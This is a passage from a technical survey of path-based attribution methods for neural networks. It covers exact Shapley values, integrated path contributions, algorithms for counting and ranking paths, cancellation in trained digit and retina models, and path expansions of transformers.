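| Automobile | 25 | 32, 32 | out of memory | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel faults | 27 | 8, 8 | out of memory | 37 | 322 | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 32, 32 | out of memory | 49 | 322 | – |
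| Annealing | 38 | 32, 32 | out of memory | 269 | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | out of memory | 13 | – | – |

On three more datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 inputs, Verified SHAP did not reach tight bounds. The dataset with 56 inputs had the smallest network of the three, with two hidden layers of four units each, so network size alone does not predict which problems are hard.

The comparison in the middle rows makes Verified SHAP look better than it should. ExactSHAP ran out of memory rather than time, and a program could avoid this by processing the coalitions in batches. For the automobile network, full enumeration takes about 3.4 billion forward passes, or roughly 6 trillion multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in seconds. For networks this small, the failure reflects a weakness in ExactSHAP's implementation more than a limit of enumeration.

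With 60 inputs, there are about 10^18 coalitions, too many for any computer to list in a reasonable time. But a 10% margin is not very informative with so many inputs. If they shared the output equally, each would get about 1.7% of it, so a 10% margin could not establish even the sign of a typical value.

Boetius and colleagues divided an image of a handwritten digit into an 8 × 8 grid of patches and treated each patch as a player, which gives 2^64 coalitions. The network had two convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers of 392 and 64 units. With a baseline of zeros, a recognisable pattern appeared after 25 seconds, and Verified SHAP found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds.

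They attribute this speed to the output being constant across many coalitions. The black background probably accounts for part of it. If zero means black, background patches already match the baseline, so many of the 64 players had no effect. A photograph with a blurred or average-image baseline would not get the same speedup.

Piecewise linearity also seems to speed up the exact calculation. On the mushroom data, the calculation for a network of eight units took 25 seconds with ReLU, 70 with Swish (a smooth relative of ReLU), and 670 with the S-shaped tanh.

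Most people estimate Shapley values from a sample of coalitions. Boetius and colleagues tested two such estimators, KernelSHAP and the newer TreeMSR. A single run of either was much faster than Verified SHAP but gave no indication of its error. Both ran out of memory before matching Verified SHAP's accuracy. Repeating KernelSHAP 100 times to measure its variation took 346 seconds on the mushroom data, while computing the exact values took 25 seconds.

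Exact values are also useful for testing estimators. Using them as the reference, Boetius and colleagues found that LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP. They also found that TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets, which earlier tests on tree models had not shown.

### Paths as players

The players can also be network paths. A path is present if it carries the actual input and absent if it carries the baseline. Two paths from the same input may be in different states, so each path needs its own copy of the input. Liu and colleagues describe this setup in connection with path patching, which measures how the output changes when chosen paths receive a different input from the rest.

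In the small network, let a1 and a2 be the copies of x1 that go to h1 and h2, and let b1 and b2 be the copies of x2. The network becomes

```
y = ReLU( ReLU(b1 − a1) − ReLU(a2 + b2 − 4) + 2 ) − 1
```

In a deeper network, a unit that feeds several later units also needs a separate copy for each of them, because the paths through it can be in different states.

For any one of k paths, the other k − 1 can be present or absent in 2^(k−1) combinations, which Liu and colleagues call contexts. Each of the four paths here has eight contexts. Because g stays on in all of them, the paths through h1 and the paths through h2 do not affect each other. A path's contribution depends only on whether the other path through the same unit is present, and its Shapley value is the average of its contributions in those two cases.

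| Path | Effect if all others are absent | Effect if all others are present | Shapley value | Integrated path contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → g → y | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| x2 → h1 → g → y | +4 | +3 | +3.5 | +4 |
| x1 → h2 → g → y | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| x2 → h2 → g → y | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| **Total** | **4** | **0** | **+2** | **+2** |

Testing each path in a single context gives totals of 4 or 0, although the output changed by 2. The Shapley values and the integrated path contributions both sum to 2, but they differ for every path. The Shapley values split h2's effect of −1 equally between its two paths, because h2 stays off unless both are present. The integrated contributions split it in the ratio 1 to 4, because x2 moved four times as far as x1.

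### When the two kinds of path value agree

Liu and colleagues give an example in which they match. Their toy network has inputs a and b, a unit c that multiplies them, and an output d = a + b − c, so that

```
d = a + b − ab
```

Here c computes a product, so this is not a ReLU network. It has four paths, because a and b each reach d both directly and through c. With a zero baseline, the direct paths contribute a and b whichever other paths are present. The path from a through c contributes −ab if the path from b through c is present and nothing otherwise, so its Shapley value is −ab/2. The integrated contribution is the same. At a fraction α of the way along the integration line, the slope of d with respect to a through c is −αb. This slope averages −b/2 over the line, and multiplying by a gives −ab/2.

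The agreement follows from a result the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1972. Suppose each player joins at a random time between 0 and 1, so that by time α each has joined with probability α. Averaging each player's marginal contribution over these random arrivals gives its Shapley value. In the toy network, both copies that feed c are present with probability α², so the expected value of c is α²ab. On the integration line, c is αa times αb, which is also α²ab.

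The two calculations match whenever the output is multilinear in the paths' copies of the input, meaning that no term contains the same copy as a factor more than once. A linear network meets this condition, and so does a ReLU network if its gates stay the same across all contexts and along the integration line, because it then behaves as a linear network.

When gates change, the two calculations usually differ. In the small network, ReLU(h2) is 1 when both of its paths have joined and 0 otherwise, so its expected value at time α is α². On the integration line, ReLU(h2) stays at 0 until α = 0.8 and then rises linearly to 1. Both go from 0 to 1, so the totals agree, but they take different values in between and divide the change differently.

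Path Shapley values also lack a useful property of integrated path contributions, which always add up to the integrated gradient of each input. In the small network, the path Shapley values do add up to the input values of −1 and +3. This network is different:

```
y = ReLU( ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 2 )
```

The output is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0). If the inputs are the players, both are necessary for a positive output, so each gets ½. If the paths are the players, all three are necessary, so each gets ⅓ and the two paths from x1 get ⅔ in total. Merging the two identical units into one with an outgoing weight of 2 leaves the function unchanged but reduces x1's path-based share to ½. The integrated contributions give x1 ⅔ in both versions of the network.

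Each path has too many contexts for exact path Shapley values to be computed in all but the smallest networks, unless the paths separate into independent groups as they do above. Liu and colleagues studied 16,384 paths in their digit classifier, and the number of contexts for each path has 4,932 digits. Integrated path contributions need only one pass along the integration line.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of each of the 100 strongest of these paths in 3,001 contexts, made by randomly resetting other units in the first hidden layer to their baseline values. The integrated contributions followed the measured effects closely, and the differences were much smaller than many of the variations between contexts. This suggests that the two kinds of value may often be similar in trained networks. The evidence is only indirect, however, because the contexts did not vary the other paths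 through the same first-layer unit, and those paths share the measured path's later gates most directly.

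## How the number of paths grows and what can be computed without listing them

The small network has four paths that start at an input. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the number of such paths is the number of inputs times the number of units in each hidden layer. Bias paths can start at any hidden layer, so their count has one term per layer. With d inputs, hidden layers of n1, n2, …, nL units and one output, the counts are

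```
input paths = d · n1 · n2 · … · nL
bias paths  = (n1 · n2 · … · nL) + (n2 · … · nL) + … + nL + 1
```

The final 1 is the output bias. For the small network, this gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 input paths and 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 bias paths, the eight listed earlier.

The table gives the formulas' results for larger networks, assuming 4 bytes of memory per input path and a program that handles a billion paths a second.

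| Network | Input paths | Bias paths | Memory | Time to list | Multiplications in a forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 4 | 4 | 16 bytes | 4 nanoseconds | 7 |
| 2 inputs, layers of 8 and 8 | 128 | 73 | 512 bytes | 0.1 microseconds | 88 |
| 4 inputs, three layers of 16 | 16,384 | 4,369 | 66 KB | 16 microseconds | 592 |
| 784 inputs, three layers of 128 | 1.6 billion | 2.1 million | 6.6 GB | 1.6 seconds | 133,248 |
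| 784 inputs, twelve layers of 128 | 1.5 × 10^28 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^28 bytes | 480 billion years | 280,704 |

These figures are for one image and one output. A digit classifier has ten outputs, so a full list for the three-layer network would take 66 GB per image.

Between the last two rows, listing every path goes from easy to impossible within a few layers. With four hidden layers of 128 units, the list takes 842 GB and three and a half minutes. With five it takes 108 terabytes and seven and a half hours, with six it takes 40 days, and with seven it takes 14 years. A program can save memory by adding each path to a running total and discarding it, but this does not save time. Using a thousand processors would extend the limit by less than two layers.

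Researchers have usually stopped well short of these limits. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023) note in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* that the study that introduced influence paths listed and ranked all of the roughly 40,000 paths in a two-layer language model. A follow-up study on BERT, a larger model, had to approximate.

### How much inactive gates save

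A path through a unit that is off contributes nothing, so a program can skip it. If half the units in each layer are on, each hidden layer halves the number of active paths. In the three-layer digit network, this leaves about 206 million of the 1.6 billion input paths. The program can also skip paths from black pixels. If 150 of the 784 pixels are not black, about 39 million paths remain, 42 times fewer than the full count.

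Under the same assumptions, the twelve-layer network has 7 × 10^23 active paths, which would take 22 million years to list. Closed gates remove a larger share of paths in deeper networks, but each added layer of 128 units still multiplies the number of active paths by 64.

Skipping inactive paths saves less computation for integrated path contributions, because a path counts if it is active anywhere on the integration line. In the small network, all four input paths are active somewhere on the line, so a program cannot skip any of them. Averaging over many images also reduces the saving, since a path that is inactive for one image may be active for another.

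### Why a forward pass is so much shorter

A forward pass gets the same total without listing the paths because it adds before it multiplies. At the input (1, 4), the two paths through h2 contribute 1 × (−1) and 4 × (−1). A forward pass adds 1 and 4, then multiplies the sum by −1 once.

In a deep network, this saving occurs at every layer. Each unit in the last hidden layer of the twelve-layer network combines more than 10^26 input paths into one number. Adding a layer of 128 units multiplies the number of paths by 128 but adds only 128 × 128 = 16,384 multiplications to the forward pass.

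Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating slopes, works in the same way from the output towards the inputs. A forward and a backward pass give the sum of the path terms through any unit, which is the unit's output times the slope of y with respect to that output. For h2 at (1, 4), the three path terms are −1, −4 and +4, and their sum is 1 × (−1) = −1. For a connection, the sum is the output of the unit where it starts, times the weight, times the slope of y with respect to the total input of the unit where it ends.

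Liu and colleagues extend this to any subnetwork. They choose which units and connections a path may use, and set the slopes and weights of all the others to zero during the backward pass. Repeating the pass at each integration step gives the sum of the integrated contributions of all paths that use only the permitted parts. With 64 steps, this takes 64 backward passes, however many paths the subnetwork contains.

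### Other quantities from a single pass

Changing the numbers that go into a pass, or the operations it performs, gives other facts about the paths:

| Quantity | Changes to the forward pass | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of paths | Every input, weight and bias becomes 1 | 8 |
| Number of active paths | The same, with the gates from the actual input | 8 at (1, 4), 5 at (1, 2.5) |
| Path-norm | Weights and biases become absolute values, and inputs become 1 | 11 |
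| Total size of all path terms | Inputs, weights and biases become absolute values, with the gates from the actual input | 17 at (1, 4) |
| Size of the strongest input path | The same without biases, taking the largest product at each unit instead of the sum | 4 at (1, 4) |

Comparing the sum of the path terms' absolute values with the output shows how much the terms cancel. At (1, 4), the absolute values sum to 17 and the output is 3, so the positive terms sum to (17 + 3) / 2 = 10 and the negative terms sum to −7.

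The same calculation works for integrated path contributions. A ReLU path's contribution keeps the same sign along the integration line, because its gates can only switch it on or off. In the small network, the absolute slopes times the distances moved sum to 5 on the first segment and 10 on the second. Weighting these sums by segment length gives a total absolute contribution of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. The output changes by 2, so the positive contributions total 4 and the negative ones −2, which matches the earlier table.

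For a single image, Liu and colleagues could have found the opposing totals behind their digit unit without computing its 16,384 paths, but they needed the individual paths to see which ones cancelled.

### Path-norms

In the small network, the pass for the path-norm gives 2 for h1, 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 for h2, 2 + 6 + 2 = 10 for g, and 11 for y. The absolute values of the eight entries in the path-lifting also add up to 11.

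Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) show in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* that this shortcut fails if the network has max-pooling. The path-norm includes the paths through every value in a pooling window, so the pass has to add the values instead of taking the largest. With that change, the method covers most standard image networks.

Gonon and colleagues also use the path-norm to bound how fast the output can change. If no input changes by more than some amount, the output changes by at most the path-norm times that amount. The small network's path-norm is 11, but within any one of its regions the output changes by at most 2 times the largest input change.

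Path-norm bounds can be very loose for large networks. Gonon and colleagues calculated a bound on how much worse ResNet18, a standard image network, could do on new images than on its training images. The bound was about 30 orders of magnitude larger than the error they observed. Removing many of the weights lowered it by up to 13 orders of magnitude.

The path-norm can still be useful for comparing networks. In later work on pruning, Gonon and colleagues show that two passes are enough to compute the path distance between a network and its pruned version. Pruning can only move a path product towards zero, so the distance is the difference between the two path-norms. Removing the connection from h2 to g lowers the small network's path-norm from 11 to 5, which gives a distance of 6, the same as we found earlier from the individual paths.

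### The single strongest path

Below, the strongest path is the one whose contribution has the largest absolute value. Du and colleagues find a closely related path by replacing each sum in backpropagation with a maximum. Backpropagation relies on the rule a·c + b·c = (a + b)·c, and maximums follow a similar rule, max(a·c, b·c) = max(a, b)·c, as long as c is not negative. The modified backpropagation therefore finds the largest product over all paths in time proportional to the number of connections.

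A negative weight turns the largest product into the smallest, so the program of Du and colleagues keeps both the most positive and the most negative product at each unit and swaps them when it meets a negative weight. In the small network, the slope from h1 to the output is 1 and the slope from h2 is −1. For x2, the most positive product is therefore 1, through h1, and the most negative is −1, through h2. Du and colleagues rank these slopes without multiplying by the input. Multiplying by x2 = 4 gives the path terms +4 and −4.

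Another choice of operations gives the entropy of the paths, which measures how evenly the total is spread among them. The four input paths of the small network have weight products of equal size, so their entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four paths. Du and colleagues expected networks trained on harder tasks to have higher entropy, but their results clearly contradicted this, so it is unclear how to interpret the entropy.

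Their program took up to several minutes per sentence to run three such calculations on a six-layer version of BERT. They wrote the program to be easy to read and extend rather than fast.

### Ranking many paths with fixed gates

For a single input with known gates, efficient algorithms can find the k strongest paths. Taking logarithms turns the absolute value of a product into a sum, so the strongest path becomes the longest path through an acyclic graph. *Any-k Algorithms for Enumerating Ranked Answers to Conjunctive Queries* (2022) traces the long history of this problem in several fields. For layered graphs, *Optimal Algorithms for Ranked Enumeration of Answers to Full Conjunctive Queries* (2019) gives a fairly simple method that is as efficient as the best general algorithm.

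Xiong, Schnake and colleagues apply this idea to neural networks in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2023). They find the strongest path, group the remaining paths by the layer where they first leave it, and find the strongest path in each group. The strongest of these is the second strongest overall, and dividing its group again leads to the third.

At (1, 4), the path x2 → h1 → g → y ties for strongest with a contribution of +4. The only other path from x2 goes through h2 and also has size 4. The strongest path from x1 has size 1, so the path through h2 comes next.

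Xiong and colleagues published an exact search for any number of paths before Liu and colleagues published theirs, although Liu and colleagues write that, as far as they know, only Du and colleagues had devised an exact search before them, and only for one path. Xiong and colleagues designed their search for networks that process graphs and say that it works for any feedforward network. In the twelve-layer network, their formula implies roughly two billion steps for 100,000 paths, which a laptop could do in seconds or minutes.

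The exact search covers only paths through individual units. To rank routes through groups of units, where each score is a sum over many individual paths, Xiong and colleagues had to approximate. On a graph with 1,000 nodes, their approximate method found the 1,000 strongest routes in 86 seconds. They estimated that checking every route would take over 10^11 seconds, or about 3,000 years. On smaller graphs, where they could check every route, the method was generally accurate with their recommended settings but inaccurate with the simplest scoring rule.

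### Why integration makes ranking harder

An integrated path contribution is also a sum of products, one for each segment or sampled point of the integration line. For such a sum, the best way to continue a path from a unit can depend on how the path reached that unit, whereas with fixed gates it does not.

A method that stores only one best continuation per unit can miss the strongest path, because the best continuation depends on how the path reached the unit. Suppose a path reaches a unit through other units that are on only near the start of the line, and the continuation with the largest weights is active only near the end. The two parts are never active together, so a path that combines them contributes nothing, and a weaker continuation that is active earlier would be better. For a path that reaches the same unit through units that are on near the end, the continuation with the largest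 weights would be best.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) recognised this problem in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* and concluded that no such layer-by-layer method would work for integrated gradients. Liu and colleagues also know of no algorithm with a worst-case guarantee.

Research on hidden Markov models suggests that the difficulty is real. These models produce a sequence of symbols by moving through hidden states. The probability of a sequence is found by multiplying the probabilities along each path that could produce it, then adding the results. *Parsing Inside-Out* proves that finding the most likely sequence is NP-complete. The proof turns a logic puzzle with f clauses into 3f parallel chains. A sequence that represents a solution can pass through f of the chains, and any other sequence has a lower total probability.

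Each chain corresponds to one point on an integration line, because each has its own factors and the score is the sum of the products from all the chains. But the chains in the proof can have almost any factors, while a ReLU network has the same weights at every point and only its gates change. The result is therefore a reason for caution about the general problem, but it does not prove that ranking paths in a ReLU network is hard.

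A search can be fast on typical problems even if the problem is hard in the worst case. Soop and Lember's *Branch-and-bound method for calculating Viterbi path in triplet Markov models* (2025) applies a search to the same kind of sequence problem, discarding groups of sequences whose upper bounds are too low. In their simulations, it was clearly more efficient than checking every sequence.

### A search that skips most paths

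Liu and colleagues take a similar approach to integrated path contributions. Their algorithm works with prefixes, which are the first parts of paths. The prefix x2 stands for every path that starts at x2, and x2 → h1 stands for those that then go through h1. The algorithm calculates an upper bound on the size of any contribution in each group:

```
bound = Σ |v(t)| · R(t)     summing over points t on the integration line
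```

Here v(t) is the product along the prefix at point t, including the distance the input moved and that point's share of the line. R(t) is the largest absolute product along any route from the end of the prefix to the output. One backward pass per point, taking maximums instead of sums, gives R(t) for every unit.

The algorithm keeps the prefixes in a queue, ordered by their bounds. It repeatedly removes the prefix with the largest bound and replaces it with all the prefixes that extend it by one unit. When a prefix becomes a complete path, the algorithm replaces its bound with the exact size of its contribution.

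In the small network, the two segments of the integration line can serve as the points t. The table shows how the search finds the strongest path.

| Removed from the queue | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|
| All paths | x2 (4), x1 (1) |
| x2 | x2 → h1 (4), x1 (1), x2 → h2 (0.8) |
| x2 → h1 | x2 → h1 → g (4), x1 (1), x2 → h2 (0.8) |
| x2 → h1 → g | x2 → h1 → g → y (exactly 4), x1 (1), x2 → h2 (0.8) |

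The first entry is now a complete path with a contribution of size 4. Paths that start at x1 have contributions of size at most 1, so the search can return this path without examining them. If it continues, it returns the other three paths in decreasing order of size, with contributions of −1, −0.8 and −0.2.

The search is exact because replacing a prefix with its extensions never loses a path or counts one twice, and extending a prefix cannot raise its bound. When a complete path reaches the front of the queue, its contribution is therefore at least as large as that of any path not yet returned. A user can stop the search at any time, and the paths returned by then are the strongest ones, in descending order of contribution.

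The speed depends on how tight the bounds are. Liu and colleagues calculate R(t) separately for each point because a single maximum for the whole line would treat a route that is strong at one point as strong everywhere. The bound can still be too high because it may use a different route at each point, while a real path must use the same one throughout.

### Time and memory in practice

Liu and colleagues tested the search on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, looking for the 100,000 strongest paths each time. Their basic test used three hidden layers of 128 units, 32 integration steps and an average over 16 images. Search time grew roughly in proportion to layer width, more slowly than the number of steps or images, and faster than depth. The search took 11 minutes on a laptop for a twelve-layer network.

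Memory was a bigger problem. The twelve-layer search peaked at 80 GB of memory on a laptop with 36 GB, so the computer compressed data and moved some of it to disk, which may have slowed the search. Even in the basic test, the queue grew to 3.7 million entries. If each entry stores a 4-byte number for every combination of step and image, the queue takes about 7.6 GB.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding to the queue only the most promising extension of each prefix and one entry that represents all the others. This reduced the queue in the basic test to about 200,000 entries, but made the searches 1.8 to 12 times slower. They have not tested much wider or deeper networks. In a language model such as GPT-2, the slopes between layers would already take too much memory to store.

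### Why a layer-by-layer search misses strong paths

A simpler method is beam search, which keeps only the most important units or connections in each layer and follows paths through those. It can miss strong paths because positive and negative path terms can cancel in a unit's total. In the small network at (1, 4), the input path terms add up to −2 for x1 and 0 for x2. A beam search that kept only the input with the larger total in absolute value would choose x1 and discard the two strongest paths, whose terms are +4 and −4.

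The same problem arises in trained networks. To find all of the strongest paths in the three-layer digit network, Liu and colleagues found that a beam search over connections had to examine about 100 times as many paths as they were looking for, and a beam search over units about 10,000 times as many.

Lu, Wang and colleagues used a greedy version of this search on BERT, adding one component at a time and keeping the total influence as high as possible. They compared the route found for each of 100 words with 1,000 random routes. The greedy route beat an average of 999.96 random routes at the coarser of two levels of detail, and all 1,000 at the finer level. The greedy routes were therefore unusually strong, but a route can beat 1,000 random ones and still rank far below the best if there are millions of routes.

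### How few paths carry the output

Liu and colleagues found that the strongest paths, less than 0.1% of the total, account for half of the output change in the three-layer network. Accounting for the same share takes about 1% of the connections between two layers or nearly 10% of the units in a layer. They conclude that the network's computation is much sparser at the level of paths.

The percentages fall from units to connections to paths, but the counts rise. Ten per cent of a hidden layer is about 13 units, and 1% of the connections between two hidden layers is about 160. There are 1.6 billion paths in total, so 0.1% of them is 1.6 million. Reading those at one per second without stopping would take 19 days.

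The other paths can still be important when a set of paths reaches half of the output change, because contributions can be negative. The strongest path in the small network contributes +4 to a change of 2, which is 200% of the change. Adding the other three paths in order brings the total down to 150%, 110% and finally 100%.

It is more informative to compare a path's contribution with the total size of all contributions, which can be computed without listing the paths. In the small network that total is 6, and the strongest path accounts for two-thirds of it. The same comparison could show how much of the total comes from the 100,000 paths found by the twelve-layer search. Those paths are about one in every 10^23 in that network, where 0.1% of the paths would be 1.5 × 10^25.

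## What path analysis has found in trained networks

The digit network with three hidden layers has too many paths to study one by one, so for their most detailed analysis, Liu and colleagues chose one unit and followed only the paths from it to the outputs.

### An active unit with almost no effect

They looked for a unit that was often active but whose effect did not simply follow its activity, and settled on unit 13 of the first hidden layer. The unit had to be active for at least 30% of the validation images, which are held back from training. Its average absolute contribution to the correct digit's score had to rank in the top quarter, and the correlation between its activation and its contribution had to be small.

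Liu and colleagues measured this unit's contribution to each of the ten scores, using 20 images of each digit. For the most part, the unit raised some scores and lowered others in fixed proportions, with larger effects when it was more active. The exception was the score for "3", which the unit lowered on images of other digits but hardly changed on images of a 3.

The paths from this unit to the "3" score are strong, but their positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. There are 128 × 128 = 16,384 of these paths, one for each pairing of a unit in the second hidden layer with a unit in the third. On images of a 3, the positive and negative totals were each about as large as those for other scores, such as "9" and "8", on which the unit had a large net effect.

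Many second-layer units also had almost no net effect on the score, either because strong routes through the third layer cancelled out or because every route was weak.

Adding up the routes through each second-layer unit leaves 128 contributions, which also nearly cancel on images of a 3. This shorter calculation would have explained the unit's small effect.

Liu and colleagues needed a fraction of the paths about 100 times smaller than the fraction of units they needed to reproduce the unit's pattern of contributions closely. But there are 128 times as many paths as units in a layer, so a description using paths is about as long as one using units.

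### How common cancellation is

To compare many units, Liu and colleagues divide the sum of the absolute contributions by the absolute value of the total contribution. This ratio is 1 if every contribution has the same sign and grows as more of them cancel. In the small network, the ratio is 4 / 2 = 2 for the first-layer units and 6 / 2 = 3 for the four paths.

The ratio was calculated for all 128 first-layer units and all 100 combinations of a digit and a score. Excluding cases with no contributions left 12,400. The ratio was roughly three times as high for a unit's 16,384 paths as for its 128 outgoing connections. Networks trained from three different random seeds gave almost identical results.

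Some increase was inevitable, because splitting a contribution into smaller parts cannot reduce the measured cancellation and often raises it. Chance could also produce a large increase. If 128 contributions of equal size had random signs, the size of their sum would average only about 7% of their combined size. All three networks were trained, so the comparison shows that cancellation is common in trained networks but not that training causes it.

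### Paths between cell types in a model retina

A list of paths is much easier to read when each entry stands for a large group of paths. Liu and colleagues studied a convolutional network that predicts the firing of 36 ganglion cells in a mouse retina. Ganglion cells carry signals from the eye to the brain. The network's input is 30 frames of a natural movie. It has two hidden layers with 16 channels each, where a channel is a set of units that apply the same weights at different positions in the image.

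Each channel represents a cell type. A channel-level path is a pair of channels, one from each layer, and combines all the network paths through those two channels. Each ganglion cell therefore has only 16 × 16 = 256 channel-level paths.

For one ganglion cell at a moment of peak firing, a receptive field built from only three of the 256 paths had a correlation of 0.95 with the full one. The receptive field describes how brightness at each place and recent moment affects the cell's firing.

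The contributions of different paths also rose and fell together. Liu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the patterns that accounted for the most variation in these contributions over the movie, and called each pattern a circuit. Four circuits accounted for 88% of the variance. They contained 15, 45, 59 and 70 paths, counting only paths with at least 5% of the circuit's largest contribution.

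The strongest negative paths went through the same second-layer channels as the strongest positive ones and became active just as the positive paths peaked. Liu and colleagues suggest that inhibition shapes or sharpens the burst of firing instead of suppressing it constantly. Each channel's totals could not have shown this because they combine both signs.

The main results held for the other cells. Across all 36 cells, four circuits accounted for a median of 82% of the variance. The cancellation ratio ranged from 2.7 to 12.8, with a median of 6.2. A second model, trained from a different random seed, gave almost the same decomposition for the cell described above.

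There is also some evidence that the circuits reflect real differences between cells. Some ganglion cells respond to increases in light and others to decreases. The main circuits of two cells had an average similarity of 0.35 if the cells were of the same type and 0.18 if they were not, even though the analysis did not use the types to find the circuits.

These results describe the model more directly than the retina. The median correlation between predicted and recorded firing was 0.42, or 0.60 after correcting for noise in the recordings. Experiments on the retina are needed to test whether the real cells cancel each other's signals in the same way.

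### Selecting paths in image classifiers

Lim and colleagues handle large networks by selecting units that support a chosen class. Their algorithm starts at the last hidden layer and works backwards:

1. Multiply each unit's value by its effect on every class score, counting only routes through units already selected.
2. Use softmax, which converts numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, to find the share for the chosen class.
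3. Keep the units with the largest shares, up to a fixed number per layer, provided that each share is above 1 divided by the number of classes.

The user also chooses how many layers to cover. For any layers below those, the method uses the ordinary affine map with all active units.

In the small network, Lim and colleagues treat y > 0 as one class and y < 0 as the other. At (1, 4), h1 contributes 3 to the first class and −3 to the second, so its share for the first class is 0.998. h2 contributes −1 and 1, so its share is 0.119. With a threshold of ½, the algorithm keeps h1 and drops h2. Lim and colleagues report shares of 0.953 and 0.269, which do not match their formula but lead to the same selection.

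The result is the explanation described earlier, which uses only the paths through h1. It is a chosen part of the exact sum, with attributions of −1 for x1 and +4 for x2.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16, a convolutional network, using ten classes from ImageNet. In the insertion test, they added pixels to a blank image in order of attribution and tracked how quickly the network recognised the class. In the deletion test, they removed pixels from the original image in the same order. A good attribution has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. They repeated both tests on ResNet-18 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10.

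| Method | VGG-16, insertion / deletion | ResNet-18, insertion / deletion | CIFAR-10 network, insertion / deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 0.822 / 0.255 | 0.580 / 0.210 | 0.518 / 0.198 |
| Slopes × input | 0.883 / 0.215 | 0.689 / 0.180 | 0.742 / 0.142 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 / 0.176 | 0.713 / 0.172 | 0.790 / 0.148 |
| Integrated gradients along a sequence of blurred images | 0.924 / 0.168 | 0.704 / 0.181 | 0.772 / 0.163 |
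| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.928 / 0.438 | 0.762 / 0.246 | 0.683 / 0.396 |
| Selected paths | 0.936 / 0.179 | 0.805 / 0.179 | 0.833 / 0.239 |

The selected paths had the best insertion score on all three networks but never the best deletion score. On VGG-16, their lead over integrated gradients was small, and on CIFAR-10 their deletion score was clearly worse.

The comparison with slopes times input is the most interesting because that method uses every active input path. On VGG-16, leaving out some of these paths improved both scores. This can happen because the full affine map is exact only within one region, and both tests move the image far outside it. Methods that find pixels supporting the class also score higher on the insertion test, and the selection rule is meant to find such pixels. The scores also varied with the number of layers and units selected, which are settings the other methods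 do not have.

Lim and colleagues also split the selection by starting from individual units in the last hidden layer. In a picture of a fox, one path highlighted the eyes and another the ears. When the network mistook a mantis for a prison, the paths for "prison" highlighted a background that looked like bars. These examples suggest that separate groups of paths can pick out recognisable features, but a few chosen pictures cannot show how often this happens.

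### What changes in larger architectures

The path formula applies to convolution without change, because a convolutional layer is an ordinary layer in which many weights are zero and many others are equal. Max-pooling also fits the formula for a given input, with a gate of 1 for the largest value in each window and 0 for the others. Average pooling fits as a layer with fixed weights.

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, create shorter paths. If a layer of 128 units has a skip connection around it, a path can go through any one of the units or around them all, so the layer multiplies the number of paths by 129 instead of 128. The total hardly changes, but the paths now have different lengths. When Lim and colleagues select units in every layer of ResNet-18, their formula leaves out every path that skips a layer.

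Attention, the central component of the transformers behind modern language models, causes a more serious difficulty. A transformer divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and stores a list of numbers for each one. Each layer adds its results to these lists, which together make up the residual stream. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The attention pattern, which sets how much the head copies from each token, depends on the text.

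An attention weight therefore acts like a gate that can take any value between 0 and 1. If we record these weights for one text and treat them as constants, a sum over paths can still give the correct output for that text. But attention weights, unlike ReLU gates, usually change when the input changes slightly, so the sum generally gives the wrong slopes with respect to the input.

The function x · x has the same problem. Freezing one factor at x = 3 gives 3x, which has the correct value of 9 at that point but a slope of 3 instead of 6.

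### The path expansion of 2021

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues applied a path formula to transformers with one or two attention layers and no other hidden layers. They wrote the network as a product with one factor per layer, then expanded it into a sum with one term per path from the input tokens to the output.

With one layer, the sum has a term for the direct route through the residual stream and a term for each head. The direct route can only use the current token to predict the next one, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". With two layers, a route can use one head or none in each layer. If each layer has 12 heads, this gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms. One is the direct route, 24 use a single head, and 144 use one head from each layer.

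Elhage and colleagues measured the importance of the pairs of heads without listing them. They recorded the attention patterns and kept them fixed in all later runs. In the first of these runs, they saved each head's output but added none of them to the residual stream, so only the direct route remained. In the next run, they added the saved outputs, which brought in the routes through one head, and saved the new outputs. Repeating this step brought in the pairs. The change in the model's error between runs showed how much each kind of route contributed, and the pairs contributed little.

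Yet the two layers did work together in the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found. An induction head is a second-layer head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It relies on a first-layer head that has marked each position with information about the previous token. The first-layer head affects where the second-layer head attends, so its influence is inside the attention pattern, which the sum over paths treats as given.

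Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression. The formula shows how the model works, but it contains too much for anyone to keep in mind. The researchers had much less success understanding MLP layers, the ordinary hidden layers that full transformers also contain.

### Attention heads as units

Most transformers have too many individual units for path analysis. Liu and colleagues estimate that a table of the slopes between two layers of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, would take up 2.5 terabytes. The model can process 1,024 tokens with 768 numbers each, so a layer has 786,432 values, and the table needs a 4-byte slope for every pair of values in the two layers. The same table for two hidden layers of the digit network takes up 66 kilobytes. A program could recalculate the slopes whenever it needs them, but this would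 take more time.

Grouping paths by whole attention heads is more manageable. Liu and colleagues did this for two blocks of ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images by treating small patches as tokens. In each block, a path can go through one of 12 heads or bypass them all, which again gives 13 × 13 = 169 groups. The method does not have to freeze the attention patterns because it integrates the network's slopes from an average image to the actual one.

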